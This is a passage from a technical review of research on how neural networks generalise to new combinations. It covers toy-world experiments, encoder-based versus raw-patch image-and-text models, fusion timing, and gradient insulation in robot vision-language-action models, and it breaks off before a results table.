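A perfect network scores 1, and one that always gives the average answer scores 0.

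R² on the withheld tasks rose with the number of training tasks. In worlds with more tasks, the network needed more training tasks to pass an R² of 0.95, but they were a smaller share of the total. Given enough training tasks, bigger networks did better, even though they have more room to memorise. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than perceptrons. The pattern also held in a second world, where the network chose moves on a grid to satisfy a mixture of preferences.

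Redhardt and colleagues then varied how they described the task to the network, using 16 modules with up to three in each task. For each description, they also trained a linear decoder, which can only take weighted sums of its inputs, to recover each module's strength from either the description itself or the activity of the network's third hidden layer.

| Task description | Decoding from the description (R²) | Decoding from the hidden layer (R²) | Withheld tasks (R²) |
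|---|---|---|---|
| List of module strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The list after a fixed rotation | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The list scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| The list with its number ranges shuffled | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Worked examples only | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last row, the decoder cannot read the modules from the worked examples at all, but it can read them quite accurately from inside the network. The network has apparently inferred which modules are in play and represented them in a simple form. Across different sizes and amounts of data, the modules were easier to decode in networks that generalised better. Even when the input was the plain list of strengths, the later layers of unsuccessful networks lost this information. These results fit poorly with Walid Saba's comparison of a neural network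 to a fuzzy look-up table, since looking up past cases does not require breaking a new task into its parts.

The result still depended on the choice of training tasks. When one module was missing from training, the network failed on tasks that used it, as any learner would. It also did badly when the modules formed two groups that never appeared together. Making a few modules especially common did no harm, but performance fell noticeably when a few were very rare. A module that occurs in only one training task is easy to memorise as a special case.

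### More pictures or more kinds of picture

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to name two attributes of a picture, such as a digit's colour and identity. Each attribute has n possible values, and each value appears in training with k values of the other attribute. The grid of colours and shapes above has n = 4 and k = 2.

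With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations and often poor on new ones. Accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78 per cent, though it fell much less for some other attributes. Even these results are biased in the networks' favour, because Uselis and colleagues picked the best version of each network by its score on the test combinations.

They then set k to 1 and enlarged the training set fourfold, for example from 7,500 pictures to 30,000, without adding any combinations. Accuracy on new combinations remained 60 to 80 per cent lower than on familiar ones. Adding combinations raised accuracy on new combinations, as did adding values to each attribute. When training covered under 10 per cent of the combinations, the networks performed at chance on new ones. Between 25 and 75 per cent coverage, they reached 60 to 80 per cent accuracy. Above 75 per cent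 coverage, they passed 90 per cent on most datasets, and the internal code for a combination became close to the sum of the codes for its attributes.

When k = 1, if one red object in training is a square, then every red object is a square and every square is red, so "red" and "square" describe the same pictures. Another 20,000 red squares would not help the network learn which of the two words applies to a red circle, which makes the failure of extra pictures less surprising. The k = 1 setting is an extreme case of the disconnected training sets on which Redhardt and colleagues also saw failure, so the experiments agree on this point.

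Giving every value two partners is not always enough either. In a different set of eight training cells, red and blue might appear only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars. Suppose the network judges redness by adding a score for the colour to a score for the shape. Raising the scores of red and blue by 1 and lowering those of square and circle by 1 leaves the total for every training object unchanged, but a red star gains a point and a green square loses one. The training data therefore do not determine how the network should judge those two objects.

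The original grid doesn't have this problem. Red shares circles with blue, blue shares triangles with green, and so on until yellow shares squares with red. Any shift that preserves the totals for the training objects must raise all the colours and lower all the shapes by the same amount, so it cancels out for new objects too. Uselis and colleagues proved that two partners per value are enough for perfect generalisation if the internal codes simply add up. By the argument above, the combinations generally have to be linked as well.

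The image networks needed to see most of the combinations, while the share that Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons needed shrank as the world grew. This may partly be because two attributes with ten values each make only 100 combinations, so even a high percentage is a small number of examples. The perceptrons were also given a description of each task, whereas the image networks had to learn colour and shape from pixels. Both results still suggest that what matters is coverage, meaning how many of the possible combinations the training data include and how well those are linked, and that more examples of the same combinations add little.

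*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites work by Chang and colleagues on the limits of pattern matching, which found that coverage alone is not always enough.

### When larger models generalise less

In those experiments, a bigger network helped when the data were varied enough. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, found a case where it hurt. They started from the observation that people who hear that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too, but are much less sure about whales.

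To see whether language models do the same, Sobotka and colleagues invented eight entities with made-up names and arranged them in a family tree with three levels of branching. The training text never mentions the tree. It only lists properties in sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly", and closer relatives have more properties in common: six for siblings, then four, then two. One entity also has a probe property that the text never gives to its sibling. The six entities outside this pair each have a control property of their own. The test is whether the model expects the sibling to have the probe property more than it expects it to have the control properties:

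induction advantage = log p(probe | sibling) − average of log p(control | sibling)

An advantage of 0.69 would mean that the model finds the probe property twice as likely as a typical control.

Sobotka and colleagues took Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion, all partway through pretraining, and resumed training them. For 5,000 steps, they included four sequences about the invented entities in every batch of 32. The rest of the training text was ordinary. The models could not have learned anything about the entities earlier because the names and properties were made up.

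The models generalised along the tree. Clustering the internal codes for the eight names recovered the tree perfectly in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties, which were the only clue to the tree, the advantage disappeared. Models that had more pretraining on unrelated text before training on the entities showed a larger advantage. This supports Eric Jang's emphasis on broad data and suggests that breadth helps even when the data have no obvious connection to the new topic.

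By contrast, increasing model size weakened the advantage. With the same data, it was largest in the smallest model of each family. In the Pythia family, larger models memorised the stated facts faster and showed less of an advantage over the first 1,000 steps. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a small model cannot store every fact separately fast enough, so it groups the entities, which is more efficient, while grouping is less necessary in a large model.

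This is good evidence that size alone does not guarantee generalisation. However, developers usually increase data along with size, and larger models may need more exposure before they group the entities. Each model also kept the learning rate from its original training run, so the models differed in more than size.

The right answer is also not certain. The text gives siblings all six shared properties equally often, but over thousands of batches it never gives the probe property to the second sibling. A careful reader might conclude that the second sibling lacks it, so a large model that does not extend the property could be making a reasonable inference from its absence rather than failing to learn the family tree.

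### Reasoning one step at a time

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is known as chain of thought. Zhao and colleagues used their toy world of letter rotations and letter shifts to test whether this helps a network recombine operations. They trained transformers with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

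On pairs of operations seen in training, every output was completely correct. After training on rotate-rotate, rotate-shift and shift-rotate, the network got 0.01 per cent right on shift-shift. It wrote the correct intermediate steps but almost always gave the wrong answer. In another test, a network trained only on rotate-then-shift was given shift-then-rotate. It always gave the right answer, but its intermediate steps were always wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the network could follow the order it was trained on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can be a mirage, built from patterns in the training data.

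Networks of different sizes failed in similar ways, and so did two existing language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters after fine-tuning on the toy data. But the network quickly learned to handle the missing combination after fine-tuning on data in which only about 0.015 per cent of the examples showed it. This fits the view that data matter more than size, though it also suggests that the network was already close to the right solution.

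The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objected that the study's network, with about 600,000 parameters, was too small to show anything about reasoning. The paper's current version includes larger models, which answers much of this objection. He also argued that shifting letters is computation rather than reasoning, because it never requires choosing between approaches or backtracking. That objection still stands, as does his complaint that the paper makes no comparison with people, who also struggle outside their expertise.

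Later experiments with a wider range of training examples had much better results. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used five operations on strings, including reversing them and removing duplicates. It left one operation out of all the multi-step training examples, so that operation appeared only on its own. The model still used it accurately in sequences of up to nine steps. Without written steps, performance was consistently poor. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that transformers trained with chains of thought generalised on compositional data, where earlier work had found that transformers struggled.

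Written steps probably help because they turn one unfamiliar problem into several familiar ones. After each step, the model can read its intermediate result and apply a single operation it was trained on. But Zhao and colleagues' networks also wrote steps, so steps alone can't explain the difference. Their test had only two operations in two positions, which made four combinations, one of them missing from training. The later study used more operations and trained the model on each separately, making it more likely to treat them as interchangeable parts. Even then, the model did worse on long problems when trained only on single steps than when its training included short chains.

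*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) tested reinforcement learning in which the reward depends only on the final answer. A transformer that practised on problems of at most four steps solved problems of up to eleven. In this experiment, at least, such training could extend a skill to longer problems without any examples of that length.

### Networks built from modules

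Before these studies, several researchers had tried to get the same flexibility by building networks out of modules. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, tested this by showing networks pictures of scattered letters and digits, drawn from a set of 36, and asking questions such as whether an A is to the left of a B. In the hardest version, each character on the left of a question had only one partner on the right. The training set always contained a million examples, so adding partners meant fewer pictures for each question.

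The best network was a tree of three modules that Bahdanau and colleagues wired by hand. Two modules each received one character's name, and the third combined their results using the word for the relation. The tree generalised almost perfectly even with one partner per character, whereas the same modules in a simple chain did barely better than guessing. The researchers also had the network learn which word each module should attend to, and compared it with MAC, a general-purpose network for visual reasoning.

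| Network | Error, 1 partner | Error, 2 partners | Error, 18 partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with learned attention to words | 27.2% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| MAC | 13.7% | 9.2% | 0.5% |

Another version had to learn whether to use the tree or the chain. With one partner per character and one type of module, its error was 0.2 per cent if it started out strongly favouring the tree and 32 per cent if it started with the chain strongly favoured. Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that end-to-end learning often fails to find the structure that generalises.

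The successful tree was also trained end to end in the gradient sense, since errors in the final yes-or-no answer adjusted all three modules together. The designers fixed only the wiring by hand. The experiment is therefore evidence for built-in structure, especially when data are sparse, but offers little evidence on whether to train the parts separately. More varied training data also removed much of the difference. With two partners instead of one, nine out of ten runs of the network with learned attention were almost perfect.

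Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, ran a much larger comparison, with about 20,000 small models. In their simplest tasks, the input is two numbers and the label of a rule, and each rule combines the numbers with different weights. They varied the number of rules from 2 to 32 and compared four designs:

- a single network
- a set of modules that learned from the whole input how much each should contribute
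- a similar set that chose between modules using only the rule's label
- a set in which the experimenters assigned one module to each rule.

The last design performed best most often, and its advantage was greatest with many rules. Modules that learned how to divide the work beat the single network only by a small margin. Some of them covered several rules while others did almost nothing, and this imbalance got worse as the number of rules grew. With only a few rules, the single network was often as good or better. Mittal and colleagues also tested the models on mildly unfamiliar data, such as inputs with a wider spread or longer sequences, and found that specialisation helped there too.

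The winning design is closer to separate training than Bahdanau and colleagues' tree is. In the simplest tasks, only the assigned module contributes to the answer, so only that module gets a gradient. The modules therefore learn much as they would if trained separately, and they beat the designs that learned everything jointly. This counts against the claim that joint training is necessary, but the experimenters had to know the rules and which one applied to each example, and with real data someone would have to discover both.

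### What small networks cannot show about large ones

A success in a small experiment shows that something is possible. Redhardt and colleagues showed with perceptrons that a network needs no built-in modules to recombine what it has learned. Their result doesn't show that text and pictures from the web provide the right coverage, and they note that nobody knows the process that generates real data well enough to check. Uselis and colleagues' study of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, gives reason to doubt the coverage. Most of the adjective-noun pairs they looked at never occurred, and plausible ones such as "melted apple" were rare or absent.

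Failures in small experiments are just as hard to extend to large models, because large models have already had a great deal of training. Uselis and colleagues tested this with CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels. They froze both models and trained small classifiers on their internal representations. The pretrained models did better on new combinations than a network trained from scratch, and exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on some attributes. None was perfect, and all improved when the classifiers were trained on more combinations, so pretraining seems to reduce the need to train on many combinations but not eliminate it.

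Redhardt and colleagues looked for a more direct link by testing four image generators on prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. A generator succeeded more often on the kinds of prompt whose parts a linear decoder could recover from its internal activity. Decodability accounted for 49 to 76 per cent of the variation in success, depending on the generator. This suggests that large models combine concepts in a similar way to the small ones, but the evidence is correlational, and a difficult prompt could easily lower both decodability and success.

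Small experiments provide the least evidence about behavioural alignment. The perceptrons generalised to new combinations with no training on human preferences, so strictly speaking they are a counterexample to the claim that alignment is necessary. But in an invented world, the training objective specifies exactly what the experimenter wants. A network that learns the rule will also behave as intended on new combinations, so these experiments can't test whether a network could have the ability but not behave as intended.

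## Image-and-text models trained together or assembled from parts

Some developers build image-and-text models by joining an existing image encoder to an existing language model, while others train one network on both images and text from the start. Comparing the two kinds of model can test joint training at a more useful scale than experiments in invented worlds.

### How a picture gets into a language model

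A language model works on vectors, one for each token, so a picture also has to become a list of vectors. A typical image encoder divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches and produces a vector for each, taking the surrounding patches into account. A small connecting layer then converts these into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. In the simplest version, which *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes, the encoder and the language model are both frozen and only the connecting layer learns. That layer can be as simple as

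v′ = Wv + b

where v is a vector from the encoder, W is a matrix and b is a fixed shift. The same W and b apply to every patch of every picture. The layer can therefore rotate and stretch the whole space, but it can't correct thousands of kinds of object one by one.

Representational alignment should help the connecting layer generalise. If the encoder and the language model both place cats near dogs and far from lorries, a layer fitted on cats and lorries should put dogs in roughly the right place too. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, note that separately pretrained vision and language models often need surprisingly little adaptation. One likely reason is that encoders such as CLIP learned partly from captions, so language had already shaped their representations. Even assembled models usually benefit from earlier joint training on images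 and text.

When the image encoder is frozen, training can't use errors in the final answer to improve it. If the encoder discards the small print on a label, it will keep doing so, and the connecting layer can't recover the text.

The alternative is to drop the encoder. A single layer turns raw image patches into vectors, and the main network learns to interpret them while it learns to predict text. Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified is a recent example.

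Papers use "early fusion" and "late fusion" in different ways. Shukor and colleagues base the distinction on whether a model has a separate image encoder, while Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, base it on when images enter training. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classes LLaVA as early fusion, even though it is assembled from parts. A result favouring early fusion can therefore mean different things in different papers.

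### Two designs trained from scratch

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models with roughly 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters. Their main comparison is between a network that takes in raw patches and one with a separate image encoder. The usual training mixture was 45 per cent captioned images, 45 per cent documents that interleave text and pictures, and 10 per cent plain text. They fitted the results with

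L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the lowest loss possible on the data. For the raw-patch design, α was 0.301 and β was 0.335. Doubling the model's size therefore reduces the second term by about 19 per cent but doesn't change the third, which falls by about 21 per cent when the amount of data doubles.

With the best balance of model size and training data, loss was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.0492 for the raw-patch design and −0.0494 for the design with an encoder, so ten times more computation lowers the loss by about 11 per cent in both. The raw-patch models did slightly better at small sizes, but this advantage shrank as the models grew.

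After fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model without an encoder averaged 47.6 per cent on questions about images, compared with 46.8 per cent for the one with an encoder. Most of the difference came from questions that involved text in pictures or needed outside knowledge. The model with an encoder scored very slightly higher on two broader tests.

Shukor and colleagues trained both designs from scratch, with all the parts learning together, so their study doesn't compare joint training with assembly. Their result shows that a network trained end to end doesn't need a separate image encoder, but not whether training the encoder separately would have done any harm.

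### Starting from parts that already work

A second test by Shukor and colleagues comes closer. They took DCLM-1B, a language model trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text, continued its training with images, and compared it with a model trained from scratch on the mixture of images and text. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions in fewer than 100 billion tokens, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on interleaved documents and plain text. Training from scratch appears to take less compute if the original language model's training is counted, but not for a developer who already has such a model.

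They tested full assembly only in an appendix, by joining DCLM-1B to CLIP. They varied how fast the encoder learned relative to the rest of the model:

| Encoder's learning rate | Average loss | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the rest | 2.513 | 43.5% |
| One tenth | 2.477 | 52.3% |
| One hundredth | 2.476 | 53.8% |
| Zero (frozen) | 2.474 | 54.1% |

Freezing the encoder worked best. Training everything at the full learning rate lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points, presumably because large updates overwrote what CLIP had learned. Joint training with smaller updates did almost as well as freezing, so joint training isn't harmful in itself. But the best model's encoder received no gradients from the final objective, which counts against the view that joint training is necessary. In the table, a difference of only 0.04 in loss went with a very large difference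 in accuracy, so small differences in loss can matter.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared a pretrained encoder with raw patches more systematically. They tested mixture-of-experts language models of eleven sizes, with 71 million to 2.4 billion active parameters, each with and without SigLIP 2, an encoder pretrained on images and text. The encoder was trained along with the rest of the model, so this experiment tests the value of using a pretrained encoder, not of freezing it.

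The two versions had almost the same loss on text. At the largest budget in the fit, the raw-patch version needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same loss on image data. Its loss was falling faster, though, and Chen and colleagues predict that it will catch up at about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Recent flagship models use roughly a thousand times that much. The prediction extends the curves beyond the measured range and assumes an encoder of fixed size. They expect the raw-patch version to catch up first on science questions, which depend mostly on language, and much later on captions and on reading text in images.

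During training, the raw-patch models improved slowly and then suddenly. As the loss dropped sharply in the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of one layer's attention on image tokens rose from 22 to 65 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that progress is slow at first because the loss covers only text tokens, so the network learns about images only when text tokens attend to them, and attending to image vectors that are still uninformative does little to reduce the loss. A pretrained encoder avoids this slow start. With enough training, the raw-patch network also overcomes it, and its early layers do much of what the encoder would otherwise do.

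### Whether to add images early or late

Liew and colleagues studied whether to introduce images at the start of training or later, using models with 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters. Every model, including the early-fusion ones, began with a SigLIP 2 encoder that others had already trained. All weights could change once images were introduced, so the experiment compares two schedules for joint training.

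Their scaling law has four terms:

- a floor that no amount of training removes
- a term that falls as useful data accumulate
- a term that falls as the model grows
- a shift towards the new mixture of data, which lowers the loss on captions and raises it on text.

The second term weights text and caption tokens differently depending on which kind of data is being predicted. For predicting captions, a text token counts as only 0.013 of a caption token, so 100 billion text tokens help about as much as 1.3 billion caption tokens. For predicting text, a caption token counts as 0.44 of a text token.

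The size of the shift depends on R, the share of image-and-caption tokens in the mixture:

ρ(R) = kR / (kR + 1 − R)

The constant k is about 1.95 for caption loss and 0.105 for text loss. When R is 45 per cent, the shift reaches 61 per cent of its maximum for captions but only 8 per cent for text. When R is 78 per cent, it reaches 87 per cent for captions and 27 per cent for text. If a developer adds the same images later, those images have to make up a larger share of the remaining training, which helps with captions but harms text.

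The benefit for captions shrinks roughly as N^(−0.5), so quadrupling the model's size should halve it. The harm to text stays about the same. The results for two schedules, both with a total budget of about 56 billion tokens, fit this fairly well:

| Model | Images added | Caption loss | Text loss | Score on MME, a visual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | At the start | 1.149 | 3.410 | 67.0% |
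| 300 million | After 24,000 steps | 1.049 | 3.534 | 68.8% |
| 1 billion | At the start | 0.966 | 3.026 | 70.6% |
| 1 billion | After 24,000 steps | 0.903 | 3.159 | 70.9% |

The late schedule's advantage on captions fell from 0.100 to 0.063, somewhat less than the law predicts for a model about four times larger. Its disadvantage on text hardly changed. An even later schedule, which used no text after introducing images, nearly doubled the text loss. That is a good reason to keep text in the mixture, but it isn't a fair measure of how much late fusion worsens performance.

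Lower caption loss did not reliably bring better scores on visual tests. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the schedule that added images latest had a caption loss 10 per cent lower than the one that added them earliest. It scored lower on MME (68.4 against 70.6 per cent) and slightly higher on GQA (42.1 against 41.3 per cent). Liew and colleagues suggest that visual questions also need language skills, so improving one ability at the other's expense may not raise scores overall. Scores on a third test, which uses documents, tended to rise as caption loss fell in the larger model, but not in the smaller one. These correlations are uncertain because each model had only five or six schedules. Liew and colleagues reasonably recommend adding images early, but their late-start models could still answer visual questions about as well, provided training continued to include text.

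Han, Tong and colleagues at Meta (2026) argue more strongly for introducing images early in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*. They trained each model on a trillion tokens and delayed the images by up to 800 billion tokens. Most visual scores fell steadily as the delay grew. However, half of the tokens after the delay were for vision, so the model with no delay was trained on 500 billion vision tokens and the model with the longest delay on only 100 billion. The lower scores could be due to having less visual data.

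A larger experiment avoids this problem. Han and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts models with 13.5 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, using the same number of vision tokens for each. One model was trained on images from the start, and the other only after 60 per cent of training. The early model averaged 41.4 per cent on visual understanding and 52.9 per cent on language, compared with 40.7 and 51.8 per cent for the late model. The late model was better at reading text and charts. The differences are small, and each model was trained only once.

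Han and colleagues also report what they call vision laziness. They gave models different amounts of text-only training, then the same amount of training with images, and the models with more text-only training directed less attention to image tokens. This could help explain why some models seem to guess from the wording of a question without using the picture. But the study's default set-up uses a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, so even the models that Han and colleagues describe as jointly trained contain a part that training does not update.

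### Sharing and specialising within one network

Images and text might compete for the same weights, as in the Average Trap that Liao and colleagues proposed. Han and colleagues tested this by changing which parts of a network images and text shared. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is lower for better models.

With deliberately simple data, a network fully shared between images and text had a text perplexity 0.27 higher than a network trained only on text. When images and text had separate feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, but shared attention, perplexity was 0.21 lower than in the text-only network. Separating everything, including attention, removed the benefit. With real photographs, even the partly separated network did slightly worse on text than the text-only one, by 0.075. Images and text therefore do compete, but how much depends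 on the data and on which parts of the network they share.

Shukor and colleagues built a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts and a learned router that sent each token to one of them. It outperformed ordinary networks with the same number of active parameters, though it had more parameters in total and its advantage shrank at larger sizes. After fine-tuning, it averaged 48.2 per cent on image questions, against 47.6 for the ordinary raw-patch model. Experts came to specialise in images or text, mostly in the first and last layers. Routing learned through joint training also did better than a fixed rule that sent images to one expert and text to another.

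Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, estimated how much computation it takes to add images without making text predictions worse. They trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 3 billion active parameters and no image encoder, using 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion of multimodal data. To match the text loss of a text-only model, they estimate that a model needs this much more computation:

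| Multimodal tokens added, relative to text | Extra computation needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 9.8% |
| 30% | 16.9% |

If the model learned nothing about text from the added data, the extra computation should match the first column. The added data seem to help with text, perhaps partly because they contain captions and documents as well as pictures.

Wu and colleagues also found better performance on spatial puzzles written entirely in words, such as finding a route through a maze, and the benefit grew with model size. This is more interesting than a lower loss because it suggests that something learned from images carried over to text. However, the size of the effect is uncertain. On SpatialEval, which includes these puzzles, the largest text-only model scored 36.0 per cent at the end of training and the one with the most images scored 41.4, but the text-only model had scored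 40.3 per cent 25 billion tokens earlier. The model with images also had more training data overall, and Wu and colleagues did not compare it with an assembled model.

### Whether these models need joint training

The comparisons differ in which parts had separate training:

| Comparison | What varied | Parts trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, main experiment | Separate encoder or raw patches | None |
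| Shukor and colleagues, assembly test | How fast the encoder learned | Encoder and language model |
| Chen and colleagues | Pretrained encoder or raw patches | Encoder, in one version only |
| Liew and colleagues | When images entered training | Encoder, in every model |
| Wu and colleagues | Amount of image data | None |

The assembly test provides the most direct evidence on whether all parts must learn together, and the frozen encoder performed better in it. The other studies concern layout, timing and efficiency. Where training from scratch caught up, or is predicted to, it made a pretrained part unnecessary, but this doesn't show that the part prevents generalisation.

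Most of this evidence also concerns familiar kinds of data. Shukor and colleagues measured loss on held-out examples from the same kinds of source as the training data, as did Liew and colleagues, while Wu and colleagues fitted their law to training loss. Models with equal loss can still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Nearly all these results are therefore compatible with the view that only jointly trained models truly generalise, although it would be odd for such an important advantage to show up so little in the visual tests. Robot models, which add actions to similar networks, are tested more directly on unfamiliar objects and rooms.

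In one experiment on missing concepts, Han and colleagues used computer-generated scenes of simple objects to train a network both to answer questions about pictures and to draw pictures from descriptions. They removed a concept, such as yellow, from the drawing examples but kept it in the questions and captions. When asked to draw yellow objects, the network did no better than one that had never encountered yellow in either task. Neither colours nor shapes transferred in either direction. Size, number and spatial relations transferred partly from answering questions to drawing, but very little from drawing to answering questions.

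Training networks on both tasks together was therefore not enough for them to use a colour in one task after learning it only in the other. Still, networks that had learned to draw a colour later learned to answer questions about it faster than networks that had never encountered it. They had evidently learned something useful about the colour from drawing it, but needed examples of question answering before they could apply it to that task.

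## Robots and cars: what joint training helps and harms

A robot that tidies kitchens keeps meeting objects and rooms that were not in its training data, so robot models face a harder test of generalisation than most image-and-text models. Engineers usually start with a working image-and-text model and attach a new network to control the motors. They then have to decide whether to train the two jointly, so that errors in the robot's movements change the old model as well as the new network.

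### From pictures and words to movements

The combined network is called a vision-language-action model. It takes camera images, an instruction such as "put the spoon in the bin" and the robot's joint positions, and outputs a short sequence of movements. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) trace the approach to RT-2, which represented robot movements as text tokens. The pretrained image-and-text model, or backbone, links the word "spoon" to pictures of spoons before it is trained on any robot data.

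Writing movements as tokens is slow. A later model of this kind needed about 0.75 seconds to compute one second of movement. Many newer models therefore add an action expert, a smaller network that reads the backbone's internal vectors and produces movements as continuous numbers. In the π0 models from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, the expert has about 300 million parameters and the backbone about 3 billion.

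The expert often learns by flow matching. Training mixes the correct movement a with random noise ω,

a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω

and the expert learns to predict the difference ω − a. Suppose the correct movement of a joint is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and τ is 0.5. The expert sees 0.2 and should answer −1.2. In use it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted difference in a few small steps.

### How an untrained part can spoil a trained one

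The backbone comes with useful weights, but the expert's weights start out random. Suppose the backbone multiplies its input by w and the expert multiplies the result by v. Pretraining has set w to 1, which other tasks depend on, and v happens to start at −0.5. For an input of 1 the correct movement is 1, so the model's output of −0.5 has a squared error of 2.25. The slope of that error with respect to w is

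2 × (−1.5) × (−0.5) = 1.5

and a training step of size 0.1 lowers w from 1 to 0.85. There was nothing wrong with w, but the expert was using it badly. If training continues, the model does learn the correct movement, but w ends up near 1.15, and any other task that needed it to be 1 now goes slightly wrong.

Joint training does worse when no part of the system works yet. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) stacked small modules that each had to squeeze one of ten possible inputs through four units and reproduce it. A single module has only 94 weights and learns easily. Each extra module multiplied the training effort by about ten, and with five modules, eight out of ten runs still failed after a billion gradient computations. When he put four modules on top of a network that normally reads handwritten digits with 99.3 per cent accuracy, the whole system learned nothing.

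Glasmachers also built a planner for a simple board game out of two modules, one to predict the effects of moves and one to choose them. When trained together, the modules succeeded in 47 of 100 runs, but each learned without trouble if the other was already trained. He calls his examples somewhat contrived, and modern networks have shortcut connections that help gradients through many layers. His experiments also test whether a network learns at all, rather than whether it generalises. Still, they show why training everything at once from random weights can be a bad idea.

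*Wiring Matters* (2026) found the kind of damage seen in the toy example in a robot model. It added an extra output to the model and compared training with and without that output's gradient reaching the backbone. Average success was 96.2 per cent with the gradient blocked and 85.5 per cent without the block, which was 7.6 points lower than with no extra output. The robot could still recognise and reach objects perfectly, but it became worse at connecting instructions with what it saw.

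### Stopping the gradient

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to protect the backbone. The expert still uses the backbone's vectors, but the gradient calculation treats them as fixed numbers, so errors in the expert's movements change only the expert.

On its own this would leave the backbone knowing nothing about robots. Driess and colleagues therefore compress each sequence of movements into a few tokens, which the backbone learns to predict as if they were text. The full loss is

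L = −Σ log p(next token) + α‖ω − a − f(a_τ)‖²

where f is the expert's prediction and α balances the two terms. The first term covers ordinary text and action tokens and trains the backbone, while the second trains the expert. The expert cannot read the action tokens, which would give away the answer, and the robot does not need them after training.

The study compares three regimes:

- **Frozen backbone.** Only the expert learns. Driess and colleagues report 0 per cent performance, because the backbone's pretrained vectors lack information that the robot needs.
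- **Ordinary joint training.** The expert's errors also change the backbone. Their earlier model π0, trained this way, needed 7.5 times as many steps to clear a table equally well. In one trial it ignored an instruction to pick up a spoon and picked up a piece of rubbish.
- **Stopped gradient with action tokens.** This model learned fastest of the three, followed instructions better and had the best results in the real-world tests.

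Several of these tests took place in rooms that were not in the training data. In one, a robot arm had to open a kitchen drawer, put objects in it and close it. In others, a mobile robot made a bed, put dishes in a sink, put an object away in a drawer and picked up laundry. Each model attempted each task ten times.

The comparison with π0 exaggerates the effect of the gradient, because π0 also lacked action tokens and general image-and-text data. A fairer comparison is with a version that had both but let the gradient through. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) reports p-values of 0.049 on the drawer task and 0.083 on shirt folding for the difference between this version and the insulated model. With ten attempts each, that is fairly weak evidence. On another set of tabletop tasks with unseen objects and surroundings, the insulated model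 scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, both ±0.09.

Data from outside robotics also protected the backbone. Driess and colleagues found that a jointly trained model could follow instructions well if its training included general images and text, and that this data mattered most when the robot had to handle new objects. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) likewise notes that π0.5, a successor to π0, retained its language understanding better during fine-tuning, even though gradients flowed through the whole model.

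Even so, the insulated model is a counterexample to the strict claim that all parts of a system must learn from one final objective. The expert produces the final output, continuous movement, and errors in that output are never used to train the backbone, yet the robot worked in new rooms. The backbone did learn from the same movements in another form, and a defender of joint training could point to this. But that defence weakens the claim considerably, since engineers can give separate parts suitable training targets without training them end to end.

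### Training the action expert first

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, agree that the expert's gradients can do harm, but they blame the data as well as the random weights. A robot recording may contain hundreds of images and movements but only one instruction, and the scene often makes that instruction obvious. The expert can then do well by ignoring language. Xu and colleagues put a limit on how much this costs:

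loss without language ≤ loss with language + H(instruction | picture)

H measures how uncertain the instruction is once the picture is known. If 99 per cent of pictures of a drawer come with "open the drawer" and the rest with "close the drawer", H is only 0.056. A model that ignores the instruction will do almost as well in training as one that uses it, but will fail when someone asks for the rarer action.

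Their remedy, action expert pretraining (APT), has two stages. First they freeze the backbone and train the expert to predict movements from pictures alone. Then they add the language instructions, give the expert some new layers and train the whole model. Language can still lower the loss by at most H in the second stage, but the expert has already learned most of what pictures can teach it, so language probably accounts for more of the remaining improvement.

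They tested this on simulated picking and placing. The figures are success rates in per cent:

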